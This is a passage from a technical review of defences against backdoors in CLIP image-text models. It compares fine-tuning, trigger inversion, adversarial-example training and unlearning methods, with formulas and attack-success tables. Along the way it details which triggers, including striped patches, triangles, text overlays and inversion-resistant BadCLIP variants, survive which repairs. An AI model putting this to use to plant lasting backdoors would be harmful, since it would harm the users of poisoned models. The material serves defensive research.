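| 5 | 0.00002 | 256 | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 256 | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 512 | 54.6% | 79.3% |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 256 | 49.7% | 33.0% |

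Tripling the learning rate cut the ASR from 89.1% to 16.8% but lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Doubling the number of passes also weakened the backdoor, with a similar loss of accuracy, while a larger batch, which means fewer steps, preserved more of both the backdoor and the accuracy. Singh and colleagues conclude that a high learning rate moves the weights away from their poisoned values in an arbitrary direction, and that CleanCLIP cleans a model only by damaging it.

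Every run in the table includes the single-modality loss, so the table cannot show what that loss contributes. A fair test compares fine-tuning with and without it at the same learning rate. Three teams made this comparison: Bansal and colleagues, Xun and colleagues, and Sun, Li and colleagues (*InverTune*, 2025). Each cell gives the ASR in percent, first with the image-text loss alone and then with both losses.

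| Trigger | Bansal and colleagues (small models) | Xun and colleagues (released CLIP) | Sun and colleagues (released CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.8 / 10.5 | 62.1 / 1.9 | 33.7 / 4.6 |
| Noise overlay | 99.0 / 9.8 | 40.5 / 13.3 | 64.1 / 52.4 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 98.0 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 58.4 / 25.0 |
| Regular wave (SIG) | not tested | 7.7 / 10.1 | 55.6 / 36.7 |

The small-model results contradict the claim most clearly. With the same learning rate in both conditions, adding the loss cut the ASR by about 90 points or more, while accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

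The evidence from released models is mixed. Xun and colleagues found that the added loss helped against the noise patch and the noise overlay, but it also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in both cases. Against warping and SIG, plain fine-tuning removed about as much of the backdoor as CleanCLIP and lost nearly as much accuracy. This fits the view that removal depends on how far the model has moved, regardless of what moves it. However, Sun and colleagues found that the added loss helped against every attack they tried.

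Singh and colleagues' experiment with added stripes is also hard to reconcile with their claim. They added the stripes through the single-modality loss, and the ASR of the striped overlay fell to 0.1% while accuracy did not change. The loss can evidently remove a backdoor when its augmentations suit the trigger.

The learning-rate explanation therefore holds for the striped patch, where the added loss did not help at any weight. The added loss made a large difference for the noise patch in all three comparisons, but its effect on the noise overlay ranged from large to small. Warping and SIG gave conflicting results. The two explanations may also overlap, because the added loss could work partly by moving the model further at the same learning rate. Measuring how far the embeddings moved in each run would help settle this.

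### The PAR loss

If distance from the poisoned model is what removes a backdoor, a defender can train for distance directly. PAR does this with two copies of the poisoned model. One copy stays frozen and the other learns. For each batch of N clean pairs, PAR measures how far the learning copy's embeddings have moved from the frozen copy's:

$$
S_I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|I_j - I_j^{P}\|^2
\qquad
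S_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|T_j - T_j^{P}\|^2
$$

Here I_j and T_j are the learning copy's embeddings of the j-th image and caption, and the superscript P marks embeddings from the frozen, poisoned copy. Both averages start near 0 and cannot exceed 4, the squared distance between opposite embeddings.

PAR rewards an increase in these distances up to a threshold τ:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{perturb}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_I \le \tau]\,S_I + \mathbb{1}[S_T \le \tau]\,S_T\Big)
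$$

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image-text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{perturb}}
$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the total loss by increasing the distances. Once an encoder has passed the threshold, its distance no longer counts toward the loss, and when both have passed it, only the image-text loss remains.

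Suppose the threshold is 2.15 and, in some batch, the image distance is 1.2 and the text distance is 2.3. The perturbation term is then half of 1.2, or 0.6. Training still pushes the image encoder away from its old state but no longer pushes the text encoder.

The value of 2.15 comes from Singh and colleagues, and it requires a very large change. Since the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, the average cosine between new and old embeddings at the threshold is

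$$
\cos = 1 - \frac{2.15}{2} = -0.075 \approx -0.08
$$

This corresponds to an angle of about 94 degrees. In the models that Carlini and Terzis examined, the embeddings of two random photographs had an average cosine of about 0.1. At the threshold, a photograph's new embedding is therefore less similar to its old one than the embeddings of two unrelated photographs usually are to each other.

Singh and colleagues chose a threshold of 2.15 by testing several values on the ResNet-50 with the striped patch. They picked the one that roughly matched CleanCLIP's accuracy, to compare the two methods fairly, and used it for every other trigger and CLIP encoder. A higher threshold removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy further.

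### The order of events in training

PAR makes ten passes over 250,000 clean pairs in batches of 2,048, or about 1,200 steps. The learning rate starts at 0.00003 and falls linearly to 0.000003 over the first five passes, then follows a cosine curve down to almost zero over the last five. The large early steps help the model leave its poisoned state, and the small later ones are suited to recovering accuracy.

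Singh and colleagues tracked a repair of the ResNet-50 with the text overlay:

1. The distance from the poisoned model grows quickly. The image-text loss rises sharply as the model loses its match between images and captions.
2. The ASR falls while the distance grows.
3. The distance reaches the threshold and the push stops. The image-text loss starts to fall as the model learns to match images and captions again.
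4. The ASR falls further during this recovery.
5. From time to time, the distance in a batch drops below the threshold. The perturbation term then switches back on and pushes the model away again.

The third and fourth steps matter most for the defender. A model that recovered by returning to its old weights would also regain its backdoor. The threshold prevents a return to the old embeddings, so the model has to learn a different way to match images and captions from clean pairs, none of which link the trigger to the target label.

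PAR uses about as much computation as CleanCLIP, or 1.5 times as much as ordinary CLIP training on the same number of pairs. The extra computation comes from running each batch through the frozen copy.

### Why the loss does not guarantee removal

The PAR loss contains nothing that refers to a trigger, and a model can satisfy it fully while keeping its backdoor. Suppose that both encoders rotate all their embeddings in the same way. If R is the rotation, every similarity between an image and a caption stays the same:

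$$
\langle R\,I_j,\; R\,T_k\rangle = \langle I_j, T_k\rangle
$$

The image-text loss depends only on these similarities, so it doesn't change either. Neither do the model's predictions, including "banana" for every image with the trigger. But the embeddings can end up far from where they were. In the simplest case, reversing the sign of every embedding in both encoders gives a squared distance of 4, well above the threshold, and leaves the backdoor exactly as strong.

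Training could make such a change by altering only the final linear layer of each CLIP encoder. PAR must therefore remove backdoors because of how training changes the model along the way. Training probably disturbs many learned associations at once and then restores those that the clean pairs support, rather than finding a pure rotation. This explanation fits the order of events above, but it is an inference, and the case for PAR rests on its measured results.

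### Results by trigger and encoder

The table gives the ASR, in percent, after PAR for zero-shot classification on ImageNet and for retrieval of the five best-matching captions on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, COCO | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-B/32, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 6.3 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Striped patch | 42.4 | 20.9 | 50.1 | 51.6 |
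| Noise overlay | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Striped overlay | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Triangle overlay | 10.3 | 24.1 | 15.9 | 91.5 |
| Text overlay | 18.1 | 11.4 | 37.3 | 45.4 |

PAR leaves a lower ASR than CleanCLIP in every cell, at nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (53% to 54% for the ResNet-50 and 54% to 56% for the Vision Transformer). On the ResNet-50, the gain is largest for the striped overlay, where CleanCLIP leaves an ASR of 61.8% and PAR leaves 0.1%.

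PAR often fails against the other structured triggers. The striped patch still works on 42.4% of images with the ResNet-50 and 50.1% with the Vision Transformer. The ResNet-50 figure has a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points across three runs. PAR doesn't clean either encoder of the striped patch, the triangles or the text by the 5% threshold that Verma and colleagues use.

A single test can be misleading, as the triangle overlay on the Vision Transformer shows. Its ASR falls from 99.7% to 15.9% in classification, but only from 99.9% to 91.5% in retrieval. A weakened trigger may no longer make "banana" the best match but still place it among the top five.

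Singh and colleagues also measured how often the best-matching caption was a correct one, and their results suggest that the triangles still dominate the image. After PAR, the best match was correct for 43.4% of clean images but only 2.1% of images with the triangles. With the striped overlay, it was correct for 36.6% of triggered images, close to the 39.9% for clean ones. A low ASR therefore does not always mean that the model can match triggered images to correct captions.

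They also tested ViT-L/14, a larger Vision Transformer, at a higher resolution of 336 by 336 pixels. They poisoned 1% of the pairs, twice the usual share, and enlarged the striped patch to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Trigger | Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | Poisoned | 73.5% | 100.0% |
| Striped patch | After CleanCLIP | 68.7% | 84.5% |
| Striped patch | After PAR | 65.8% | 0.0% |
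| Text overlay | Poisoned | 73.7% | 99.3% |
| Text overlay | After CleanCLIP | 68.9% | 83.4% |
| Text overlay | After PAR | 65.2% | 17.0% |

Surprisingly, PAR completely removes the striped-patch backdoor from the largest model, though it fails on both smaller ones. On the largest model, it also lowers accuracy by about eight percentage points, around three more than CleanCLIP does. Because the methods are no longer matched on accuracy, some of PAR's advantage may come from more aggressive fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues did not test this by running CleanCLIP at a higher learning rate on that model.

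PAR also worked on a small model trained from scratch on one million pairs, some of them poisoned with the Blended attack. The ASR fell from 91.3% to 0.0%, and accuracy rose slightly. But accuracy was only 5.9% before the repair, so it could not have fallen much.

### How much the distance term contributes

PAR uses a different loss from CleanCLIP, along with its own learning-rate schedule and two augmentations. The schedule and the augmentations also affect the result.

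Singh and colleagues ran PAR on the ResNet-50 with CleanCLIP's schedule and describe the effect as small. The ASR rose moderately for the striped patch, from 42.4% to 51.5%, but for the striped overlay it rose from 0.1% to 25.4%. PAR still did much better than CleanCLIP, which left an ASR of 61.8% under the same schedule and had lower accuracy. The new loss therefore only partly explains PAR's near-perfect result on the overlay, and Singh and colleagues' criticism of CleanCLIP applies partly to their own method.

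PAR's augmentations are milder than AutoAugment's. It adds random noise to an image and blanks out a patch covering 0.5% to 1% of its area, each with a probability of one half. Singh and colleagues tested combinations of augmentations on the striped overlay.

| Augmentations in PAR | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Blank patch | 52.4% | 18.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 50.9% | 0.2% |
| Blank patch and uniform noise | 50.7% | 1.0% |
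| Blank patch and Gaussian noise | 53.5% | 0.1% |

Without noise, PAR leaves an ASR of 18.7%. The striped overlay has a weight of only 0.03, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that learns to match noisy images with their captions may learn to ignore such faint patterns. The blank patch is also about the size of the BadNet trigger, which covers 0.5% of the image. Singh and colleagues present PAR as unbiased towards particular triggers, but these augmentations probably make it somewhat better at removing faint overlays and small patches.

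None of their tables includes a run with PAR's schedule and augmentations but without the distance term. That comparison would show most directly how much the term adds.

### RoCLIP and SafeCLIP as baselines

Singh and colleagues also compare PAR with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, two methods for preventing backdoors while training a model from scratch on data that may be poisoned. RoCLIP regularly replaces an image's own caption with the most similar caption from a random pool, which often pairs a poisoned image with a caption that does not mention the target. SafeCLIP first trains on images and texts separately, then sorts the pairs into safe and risky groups.

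Singh and colleagues adapted RoCLIP by using it to fine-tune the released ResNet-50 on 400,000 pairs, of which 2,000 were poisoned. The task was harder than for CleanCLIP and PAR, which trained only on clean pairs. After RoCLIP, the ASR was 1.5% for the noise overlay and 7.0% for the striped overlay, but 75.1% for the noise patch and 82.0% for the striped patch. Accuracy was 47% to 48%, about five points lower than with the other two methods.

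A higher learning rate again lowered both ASR and accuracy. Raising it from 0.000005 to 0.00002 cut the ASR of the striped patch from 82.0% to 45.0%, but accuracy dropped to 40.7%. These results suggest that RoCLIP is a poor choice for repairing an already trained model, though they are little evidence of how well it works in the setting it was designed for.

The attempt to adapt SafeCLIP failed. On a model with the striped overlay, the adapted method gave 39% accuracy and a 41% ASR, compared with 53.5% and 0.1% for PAR.

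### A test by another team

Sun and colleagues tested PAR on released ResNet-50 models with a different target label, "mushroom", and a larger cleaning set of 500,000 pairs. PAR left an ASR of 6.0% for the noise patch and 0.2% for the noise overlay, close to the original results. It left 22.9% for SIG, the regular wave, so a structured pattern was again harder to remove than noise.

In the same comparison, CleanerCLIP did better than PAR against the noise patch (3.9%) and SIG (9.9%), but worse against the noise overlay (11.4%) and warping (10.9%, compared with 4.5% for PAR). A defender who does not know the trigger therefore cannot use these results to choose between the two methods.

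## Reconstructing the trigger and training against it

CleanCLIP and PAR never show the model a trigger, so neither penalises the backdoor directly. A defender who has the weights can instead search for an image pattern with the same effect as the unknown trigger, add it to clean images, and train the model to treat those images as if nothing had been added. The search, called trigger inversion, keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the pattern's pixels. The pattern doesn't have to look like the attacker's trigger, as long as it sets off the same behaviour.

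In an ordinary classifier, the defender can search for a trigger for each class and see which class is suspiciously easy to trigger. CLIP has no fixed classes, and the target could be any text. InverTune, which Sun and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, therefore looks for the target label first, then looks for the trigger, then repairs the model. The defender needs the model's weights, some clean images and a list of candidate labels, but not the poisoned data. The experiments used 50,000 clean images from ImageNet and took the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidate labels.

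### Finding the target label

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed from the model's gradients, that makes the model answer wrongly. A universal perturbation does this to many images at once. InverTune computes one without aiming at any particular wrong answer:

$$
r^{*} = \arg\max_{\|r\|\le\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{k\neq y}\,\langle f(x+r),t_k\rangle - \langle f(x+r),t_y\rangle\Big]
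$$

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, t_k is the embedding of the caption for class k, y is the true class of x, and δ limits the strength of the perturbation r. The first term rewards similarity to the closest wrong caption, and the second penalises similarity to the right one.

In a backdoored model, the easiest wrong answer should be the attacker's, since training has already taught the image encoder to move all kinds of images towards that caption. InverTune compares the model's predictions with and without the perturbation and picks the class whose share grows most:

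$$
\hat y = \arg\max_{y}\,\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)
$$

Sun and colleagues tested this on released ResNet-50 models with the target "mushroom". One of their six attacks, BadEncoder, alters the image encoder directly, without captions, and uses a white patch as its trigger. BadCLIP's optimised patch makes triggered images resemble real images of the target. Liang (2024) argues in *BadCLIP* that this resemblance makes the backdoor hard to unlearn on clean data. The table shows the rise in each class's share, in percentage points.

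| Attack | Rise for "mushroom" | Runner-up | Rise for runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 39.9 | echidna | 23.3 |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 61.1 | doormat | 4.8 |
| Regular wave (SIG) | 37.4 | agaric | 17.6 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 26.4 | agaric | 26.0 |
| BadEncoder | 4.2 | pillow | 0.6 |
| BadCLIP | 97.2 | agaric | 2.1 |

The right label came first every time, but for WaNet it led by only 0.4 points. An agaric is a kind of mushroom, so confusing the two would have done little harm.

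A clean model can also favour one class under such a perturbation. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test on a clean CLIP, the favoured class changed from run to run, for example from "wool" to "desktop computer". A defender should therefore run the search more than once and trust a label only if it recurs.

Sun and colleagues also give a theorem that the universal perturbation will act like the trigger. Its main assumption is that the trigger shifts all images in one direction, and that this direction is the most efficient way to make them resemble a wrong caption. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so the measured results are better evidence.

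### Reconstructing a working trigger

InverTune describes the trigger by a pattern p and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the image:

$$
\tilde x = m\odot p + (1-m)\odot x
$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A mask of 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere gives a patch in a fixed place, which is how Sun and colleagues set up BadNet. A mask of 0.2 everywhere gives the Blended overlay. No combination of mask and pattern can reproduce WaNet's warping exactly.

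The search adjusts m and p by gradient descent to minimise

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.5\,\|f(\tilde x)-f(x)\| + \big(1-\text{SSIM}(\tilde x,x)\big) + 0.01\,\|m\|_1
$$

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\langle f(\tilde x),t_{\hat y}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\langle f(\tilde x),t_k\rangle/\tau)}
$$

The alignment term falls as the model becomes more confident that the altered image shows the suspected target. The second term limits how far the embedding moves. The third term uses SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look, to keep the change inconspicuous. The last term adds up the mask's values and favours a small or faint trigger.

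The search needs the second term, even though that term seems to work against the first. Without it, the pattern reconstructed for SIG worked on 10% of images instead of 76%. Sun and colleagues do not explain why, but the term may steer the search away from drastic changes that would confuse any model and towards the small shift that the backdoor responds to.

With the default weights, the reconstructed triggers worked on 76% to 91% of images, four to nine percentage points below the real triggers. For the three attacks that use a patch, the reconstructed pattern appeared in the lower right corner, where the real patch was. For the other attacks, it was irregular and looked little like the original, though the substitute for WaNet's warping still worked on 90.8% of images.

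The defender can measure the success rate of a reconstructed trigger, but not the real ASR. On the clean CLIP, the search produced patterns that worked on less than 0.2% of images. A low rate therefore suggests that either the model is clean or the search has failed.

### Tuning the affected neurons

InverTune's last step changes only the parts of the image encoder that respond to the reconstructed trigger. To find these parts, it compares neurons' activations (the numbers they output for a given input) on clean images with those on the same images plus the trigger.

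1. For each layer, take the average activations on clean and on triggered images, μ and μ̃, and compute the relative change ‖μ − μ̃‖ / ‖μ‖.
2. Keep the layers whose change exceeds the average over all layers by more than one standard deviation.
3. Within those layers, sort the neurons into two groups by how much their activation changes, using the clustering algorithm k-means, and keep the group that changes more.
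4. Fine-tune only the selected neurons for 200 steps, on a single batch of 64 clean images and their triggered copies.

For BadCLIP on the ResNet-50, the relative changes in the network's four stages were 0.14, 0.18, 0.14 and 1.38, so only the last stage exceeded the threshold of 0.99. In a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/32), the fourth and fifth of twelve blocks stood out instead, so repairing only the last layers would have missed them.

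The fine-tuning loss has two parts:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}} = \sum_{i\in C}\big(a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde x)\big)^2 + \beta\,\|s(x)-s_0(x)\|^2
$$

C is the set of selected neurons, and a_i is the activation of neuron i. The vector s(x) contains the similarities between image x and the captions, and s₀(x) is the same vector for the model before repair. The first part makes the neurons respond to a triggered image as they do to the same image without the trigger. The second keeps the model's behaviour on clean images close to what it was before repair, which is safe because a backdoored model handles those images normally.

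An encoder that gave the same output for every image would satisfy the first part perfectly. Something like this happened when Sun and colleagues set β to 0. The ASR fell to 0.004%, but clean accuracy fell to 0.12%. At the default β of 0.5, BadCLIP's ASR was 0.49% and accuracy was 55.3%. Raising β to 1.75 increased accuracy to 57.0% but also increased the ASR to 10.7%.

All the steps together took about two hours on one consumer graphics card, and the tuning itself took ten minutes.

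### Results by attack

The table gives zero-shot results on ImageNet, in percent, for the ResNet-50.

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 58.2 | 56.1 | 87.7 | 0.02 |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 58.7 | 53.5 | 96.4 | 0.14 |
| Regular wave (SIG) | 58.3 | 54.3 | 82.6 | 0.28 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 58.6 | 54.8 | 96.2 | 0.09 |
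| BadEncoder | 53.1 | 55.8 | 80.1 | 1.02 |
| BadCLIP | 58.3 | 55.3 | 98.4 | 0.49 |

Every ASR was far below 5%. In COCO caption retrieval, where an attack counts as successful if the target appears among the top ten captions, the highest remaining ASR was 1.7%.

Sun and colleagues summarise their results as an average ASR reduction of 97.87% and an accuracy loss of 3.07%. These are percentage-point changes for BadCLIP alone, where ASR fell from 98.36% to 0.49% and accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. Over all six attacks, the average ASR reduction was smaller, at 89.9 points, mainly because the other attacks started lower. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on average, including a gain of 2.7 points for the BadEncoder model. The other five models lost 3.7 points on average, and the Blended model lost 5.2.

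The repair reduced accuracy more on Vision Transformers. After a BadCLIP attack, it brought the ASR below 0.2% on both models tested, but accuracy dropped from 61.0% to 54.8% on ViT-B/32 and from 66.8% to 59.8% on the finer-grained ViT-B/16. PAR removed the noise-overlay backdoor about as completely as InverTune and kept slightly more accuracy (54.2%), but it left an ASR of 17.8% on BadCLIP.

Sun and colleagues also built two versions of BadCLIP designed to resist inversion. In the more resistant version, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 63.5% of images. Tuning against it still lowered the ASR from 99.3% to 0.01%, so a fairly rough reconstruction can evidently be enough.

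### When the label is wrong

Every step after the first depends on the label. To see how much, Sun and colleagues ran the remaining repair steps on the BadCLIP model with labels they chose themselves.

| Label given to the repair | ASR after |
|---|---|
| mushroom (correct) | 0.5% |
| agaric | 1.0% |
| maillot | 49.4% |
| cardigan | 57.6% |
| bee | 78.9% |

Reconstructing the trigger with the label "agaric" works almost as well as using the correct label, "mushroom", presumably because a pattern that makes images look like agarics to the model also makes them look like mushrooms. Using an unrelated label leaves most of the backdoor in place. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, since it was slightly higher after the failed repairs than after the successful one.

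This matters when the target is not among the candidates. Sun and colleagues argue that the 1,000 ImageNet classes will usually include a closely related class, and that WordNet can help find it. Their only example is agaric and mushroom. If the attacker chose a brand or a person's name as the target, the defender might find no related class.

*GARD* reports that InverTune picks the wrong label for BadVision, an attack that spreads a faint, optimised perturbation over the whole image. *GARD* attributes the failure to a mismatch between InverTune's local search and BadVision's global trigger. That can't be the full explanation, because InverTune identified the target labels of Blended, SIG and WaNet, which also affect the whole image. BadVision also trains the encoder to distinguish its real trigger from unrelated adversarial noise, which may be why the search fails.

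The inversion step penalises large masks, so it can miss large triggers if the penalty's weight is too high. When Sun and colleagues raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1, the success rate of the reconstructed trigger fell from 84% to 43% for the noise patch and from 76% to 0.05% for SIG. They do not report tests on the stripes, triangles and printed text that defeat CleanCLIP and often PAR.

InverTune also could not identify the target of a very weak backdoor made with about 50 poisoned pairs in 500,000, though that attack worked on only 1.3% of images.

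### Several backdoors at once

An attacker can plant more than one trigger, each with its own target. Sun and colleagues put two BadCLIP backdoors in one model, targeting "mushroom" and "lemon". The identification step ranked both labels highest, and one round of repair cut their ASRs from over 98% to 0.6% and 2.2%. The trigger reconstructed for "mushroom" also put "lemon" among the three best matches for 78% of images, so the two backdoors apparently relied on much of the same mechanism.

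When the encoder had four backdoors, three of them still worked on 21% to 23% of images after one round. A second round brought all four below 2.5%, and accuracy ended at 54.8%, down from 58.4%.

Sun and colleagues knew when to stop because they had the triggers. A defender without them would have to repeat the identification step after each round and look for another label that stands out. All four backdoors came from the same attack, so it is also unclear whether one round would weaken several backdoors of different types, such as a patch and an overlay.

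### Adversarial examples as stand-ins

If adversarial perturbations lead to the target label, a defender might skip reconstructing the trigger and train against the perturbations themselves. Kuang, Liang and colleagues (2024) did this before InverTune, in *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP*. They had observed that adversarial and triggered images have similar embeddings in a backdoored model, so they used adversarial examples as the altered images for fine-tuning. Compared with CleanCLIP, they report an ASR lower by 8.66% for BadNet, 10.52% for Blended and 53.64% for BadCLIP (probably percentage points), with an average accuracy loss of 1.73%.

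Sun and colleagues dispute the observation. They found that the two kinds of image were close to the same caption but formed separate clusters among the image embeddings. They then replaced the reconstructed trigger in InverTune's last step with the universal perturbation from the first. With this change, the ASR after repair ranged from 23% for the noise patch to 90% for the noise overlay. For BadCLIP, it was 54% with the universal perturbation, 33% with adversarial examples aimed at "mushroom", and 0.5% with the reconstructed trigger. These results also weaken their own theorem, because a perturbation that acted like the trigger should have repaired the model about as well as the reconstructed trigger did.

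They concluded that inversion is indispensable. *GARD*, published in November 2026, shows otherwise. It uses adversarial examples only, and needs neither the target label nor a reconstructed trigger. The experiments used 20,000 ImageNet samples as clean data. Training alternates between two stages:

1. For each image, compute two altered versions that move its embedding as far as possible from the original. One has a faint change over the whole image, and the other has a square patch that replaces part of it.
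2. Adjust the model so that both versions return to the embedding of the clean image, while the image-text loss maintains the match with captions.

The second stage minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{image-text}} + \lambda_2\big(1-\langle f(x^{g}),\bar f(x)\rangle\big) + \lambda_3\big(1-\langle f(x^{p}),\bar f(x)\rangle\big)
$$

where x^g and x^p are the globally altered and the patched image. The bar means that the clean embedding serves as a fixed reference, so training moves the altered images towards the clean one and not the reverse.

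There are two versions because each worked better on a different backdoored model in a preliminary experiment. On a BadVision model, the global change raised the average probability of the target by 30.6 percentage points, while the patch raised it by 0.03. On a BadCLIP model, the patch raised it by 3.4 points and the global change by 0.1. The test patch was 32 by 32 pixels in the centre of the image, while the real BadCLIP trigger was 16 by 16 pixels in the corner. A stand-in can therefore expose a backdoor without matching the trigger's position or size, but it needs roughly the right spatial form.

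*GARD* reduced the ASR to below 1% for all six attacks tested, on both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32. The attacks included BadVision and BadCLIP, but not WaNet or the structured triggers of Singh and colleagues.

The contrast with InverTune's substitution test probably comes from how each method uses the perturbations. Sun and colleagues computed one universal perturbation on the backdoored model and tuned selected neurons against it for 200 steps. *GARD* computes new perturbations for each image as the model changes, so when training blocks one way of reaching the target, the next search finds another. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

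### Searching class by class in a prompt-tuned model

Some owners adapt CLIP to a task without changing its encoders. In one such method, called prompt tuning, a small added network uses the image embedding to produce extra tokens for the class captions. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that network, so that the trigger changes the caption embeddings but barely affects the image embedding. Repairing the image encoder would not remove this backdoor.

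Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, search for a trigger for every candidate class c, using 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the classes:

$$
\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}s_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]
$$

For each class, the method runs about 32 search steps to find a pattern that makes the images more similar to that class's caption than to any other class's caption. The pattern may change each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels. The method then looks for a class whose pattern works unusually often and was unusually easy to find. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly.

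The repair also requires a small labelled dataset for the task. The method adds the pattern of the most suspicious class to the dataset's images and fine-tunes the model to predict the true labels. The results are percentages averaged over ten datasets.

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (prompt-tuning attack) | 81.8 | 81.4 | 98.5 | 7.6 |
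| The same, adapted to resist inversion | 81.6 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 4.2 |
| Blended | 81.7 | 81.7 | 99.7 | 7.6 |
| SIBA (sparse, invisible trigger) | 75.9 | 77.9 | 66.3 | 5.8 |
| WaNet | 82.1 | 82.1 | 93.0 | 5.3 |

The first attack has the same name as the BadCLIP attack that Sun and colleagues used, but it is a different attack. Every ASR ends below 10%, but only the adapted attack, which was already weaker, ends below 5%. Accuracy changes by at most one percentage point, except for SIBA, where it rises by two.

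Jindal and colleagues also ran the search on CLIP models with a backdoor in the image encoder, using noise, triangles or text as the trigger. The search distinguished the poisoned models from the clean ones. This is encouraging for structured triggers, but they tested only detection, not repair.

The search becomes unreliable when the model can barely tell the classes apart. All three errors were on datasets of aircraft types, textures or satellite images. The search is also slow when there are many classes, because it has to be repeated for each one. A scan of 50 classes took just under an hour on a data-centre GPU, so 1,000 classes could take most of a day. InverTune avoids this repetition by using a single universal perturbation.

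### Unlearning from the poisoned pairs themselves

A defender who still has the poisoned training data doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger, because the data contains the real one, though finding it is difficult. *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the defender is a company that runs a training platform and can inspect what its users upload. Its method, Unlearning Backdoor Threats (UBT), requires that data and a clean CLIP model for comparison. UBT first strengthens the backdoor so that the poisoned pairs stand out.

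In the experiments, 1,500 poisoned pairs were hidden among 500,000.

1. The clean CLIP scores how well each image matches its caption. The worst 1%, or about 5,000 pairs, form the suspicious set.
2. A copy of the backdoored model trains on these pairs until it overfits them. The loss is

$$
\frac{1}{|D_{\text{susp}}|}\sum_{j\in D_{\text{susp}}}\big(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle-1\big)^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image-text}}(D_{\text{normal}})
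$$

3. The overfitted copy scores the suspicious pairs again, and the method keeps the best matches, about 71 pairs (the square root of 5,000).
4. It combines each of the 71 images with each of the 71 captions, which gives about 5,000 pairs, and adds copies with shortened captions.
5. It fine-tunes the original backdoored model to lower the similarity of all these pairs.

The first part of the loss in step 2 pushes the similarity of every suspicious pair towards 1. An earlier version, *Unlearning Backdoor Threats* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), has a plus sign in place of the minus, which would push the similarity towards −1 and weaken the backdoor, contrary to the purpose of the step.

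Most suspicious pairs are harmless images with poor captions, and the overfitting separates them from the poisoned ones. In a test with 1,000 poisoned pairs, the average similarity after this step was 0.94 for poisoned pairs and 0.76 for clean ones. Without the image-text loss on the normal data, the two groups stayed mixed. A plausible reason is that the model can fit all the poisoned pairs at once through the trigger, but has to memorise each badly captioned image separately while training on the normal data counteracts that memorisation.

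The "token-level" part of the method shortens the captions. UBT estimates how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the match with the image and keeps only the important ones, so "a photo of a clean banana" becomes "clean banana". The aim is to unlearn the link to the target without damaging the rest of the caption's meaning.

The results are percentages for a ViT-B/32. SSBA hides a different trigger in each image, and TrojVQA puts triggers in both the image and the text.

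| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 62.6 | 61.5 | 80.9 | 0.0 |
| Blended | 62.6 | 60.6 | 98.0 | 0.1 |
| SIG | 62.8 | 62.7 | 90.9 | 0.3 |
| SSBA | 62.8 | 62.2 | 66.2 | 4.3 |
| TrojVQA | 62.5 | 62.1 | 96.2 | 0.0 |

Nearly all of this comes from finding the right pairs. When Liu and colleagues left out the shortened captions, the ASR was still only 0.01% for BadNet and 0.16% for Blended, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percentage points, down in one case and up in the other. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which unlearns the whole suspicious set, lowered accuracy by about 11 points and left BadNet's ASR at 90%, because at least 70% of the pairs it unlearned were clean.

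The first step finds only pairs whose captions don't fit, so the label-consistent attack would probably evade it, as it did when Bansal and colleagues used a similar filter. Liu and colleagues did not test this attack. UBT also assumes that the poison makes up less than 1% of the data and that a clean CLIP model is available. The second assumption is reasonable if the attack came during fine-tuning, but less so if the poison was in the web data used to train the original model.

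### Comparing CLIP with a segmentation model

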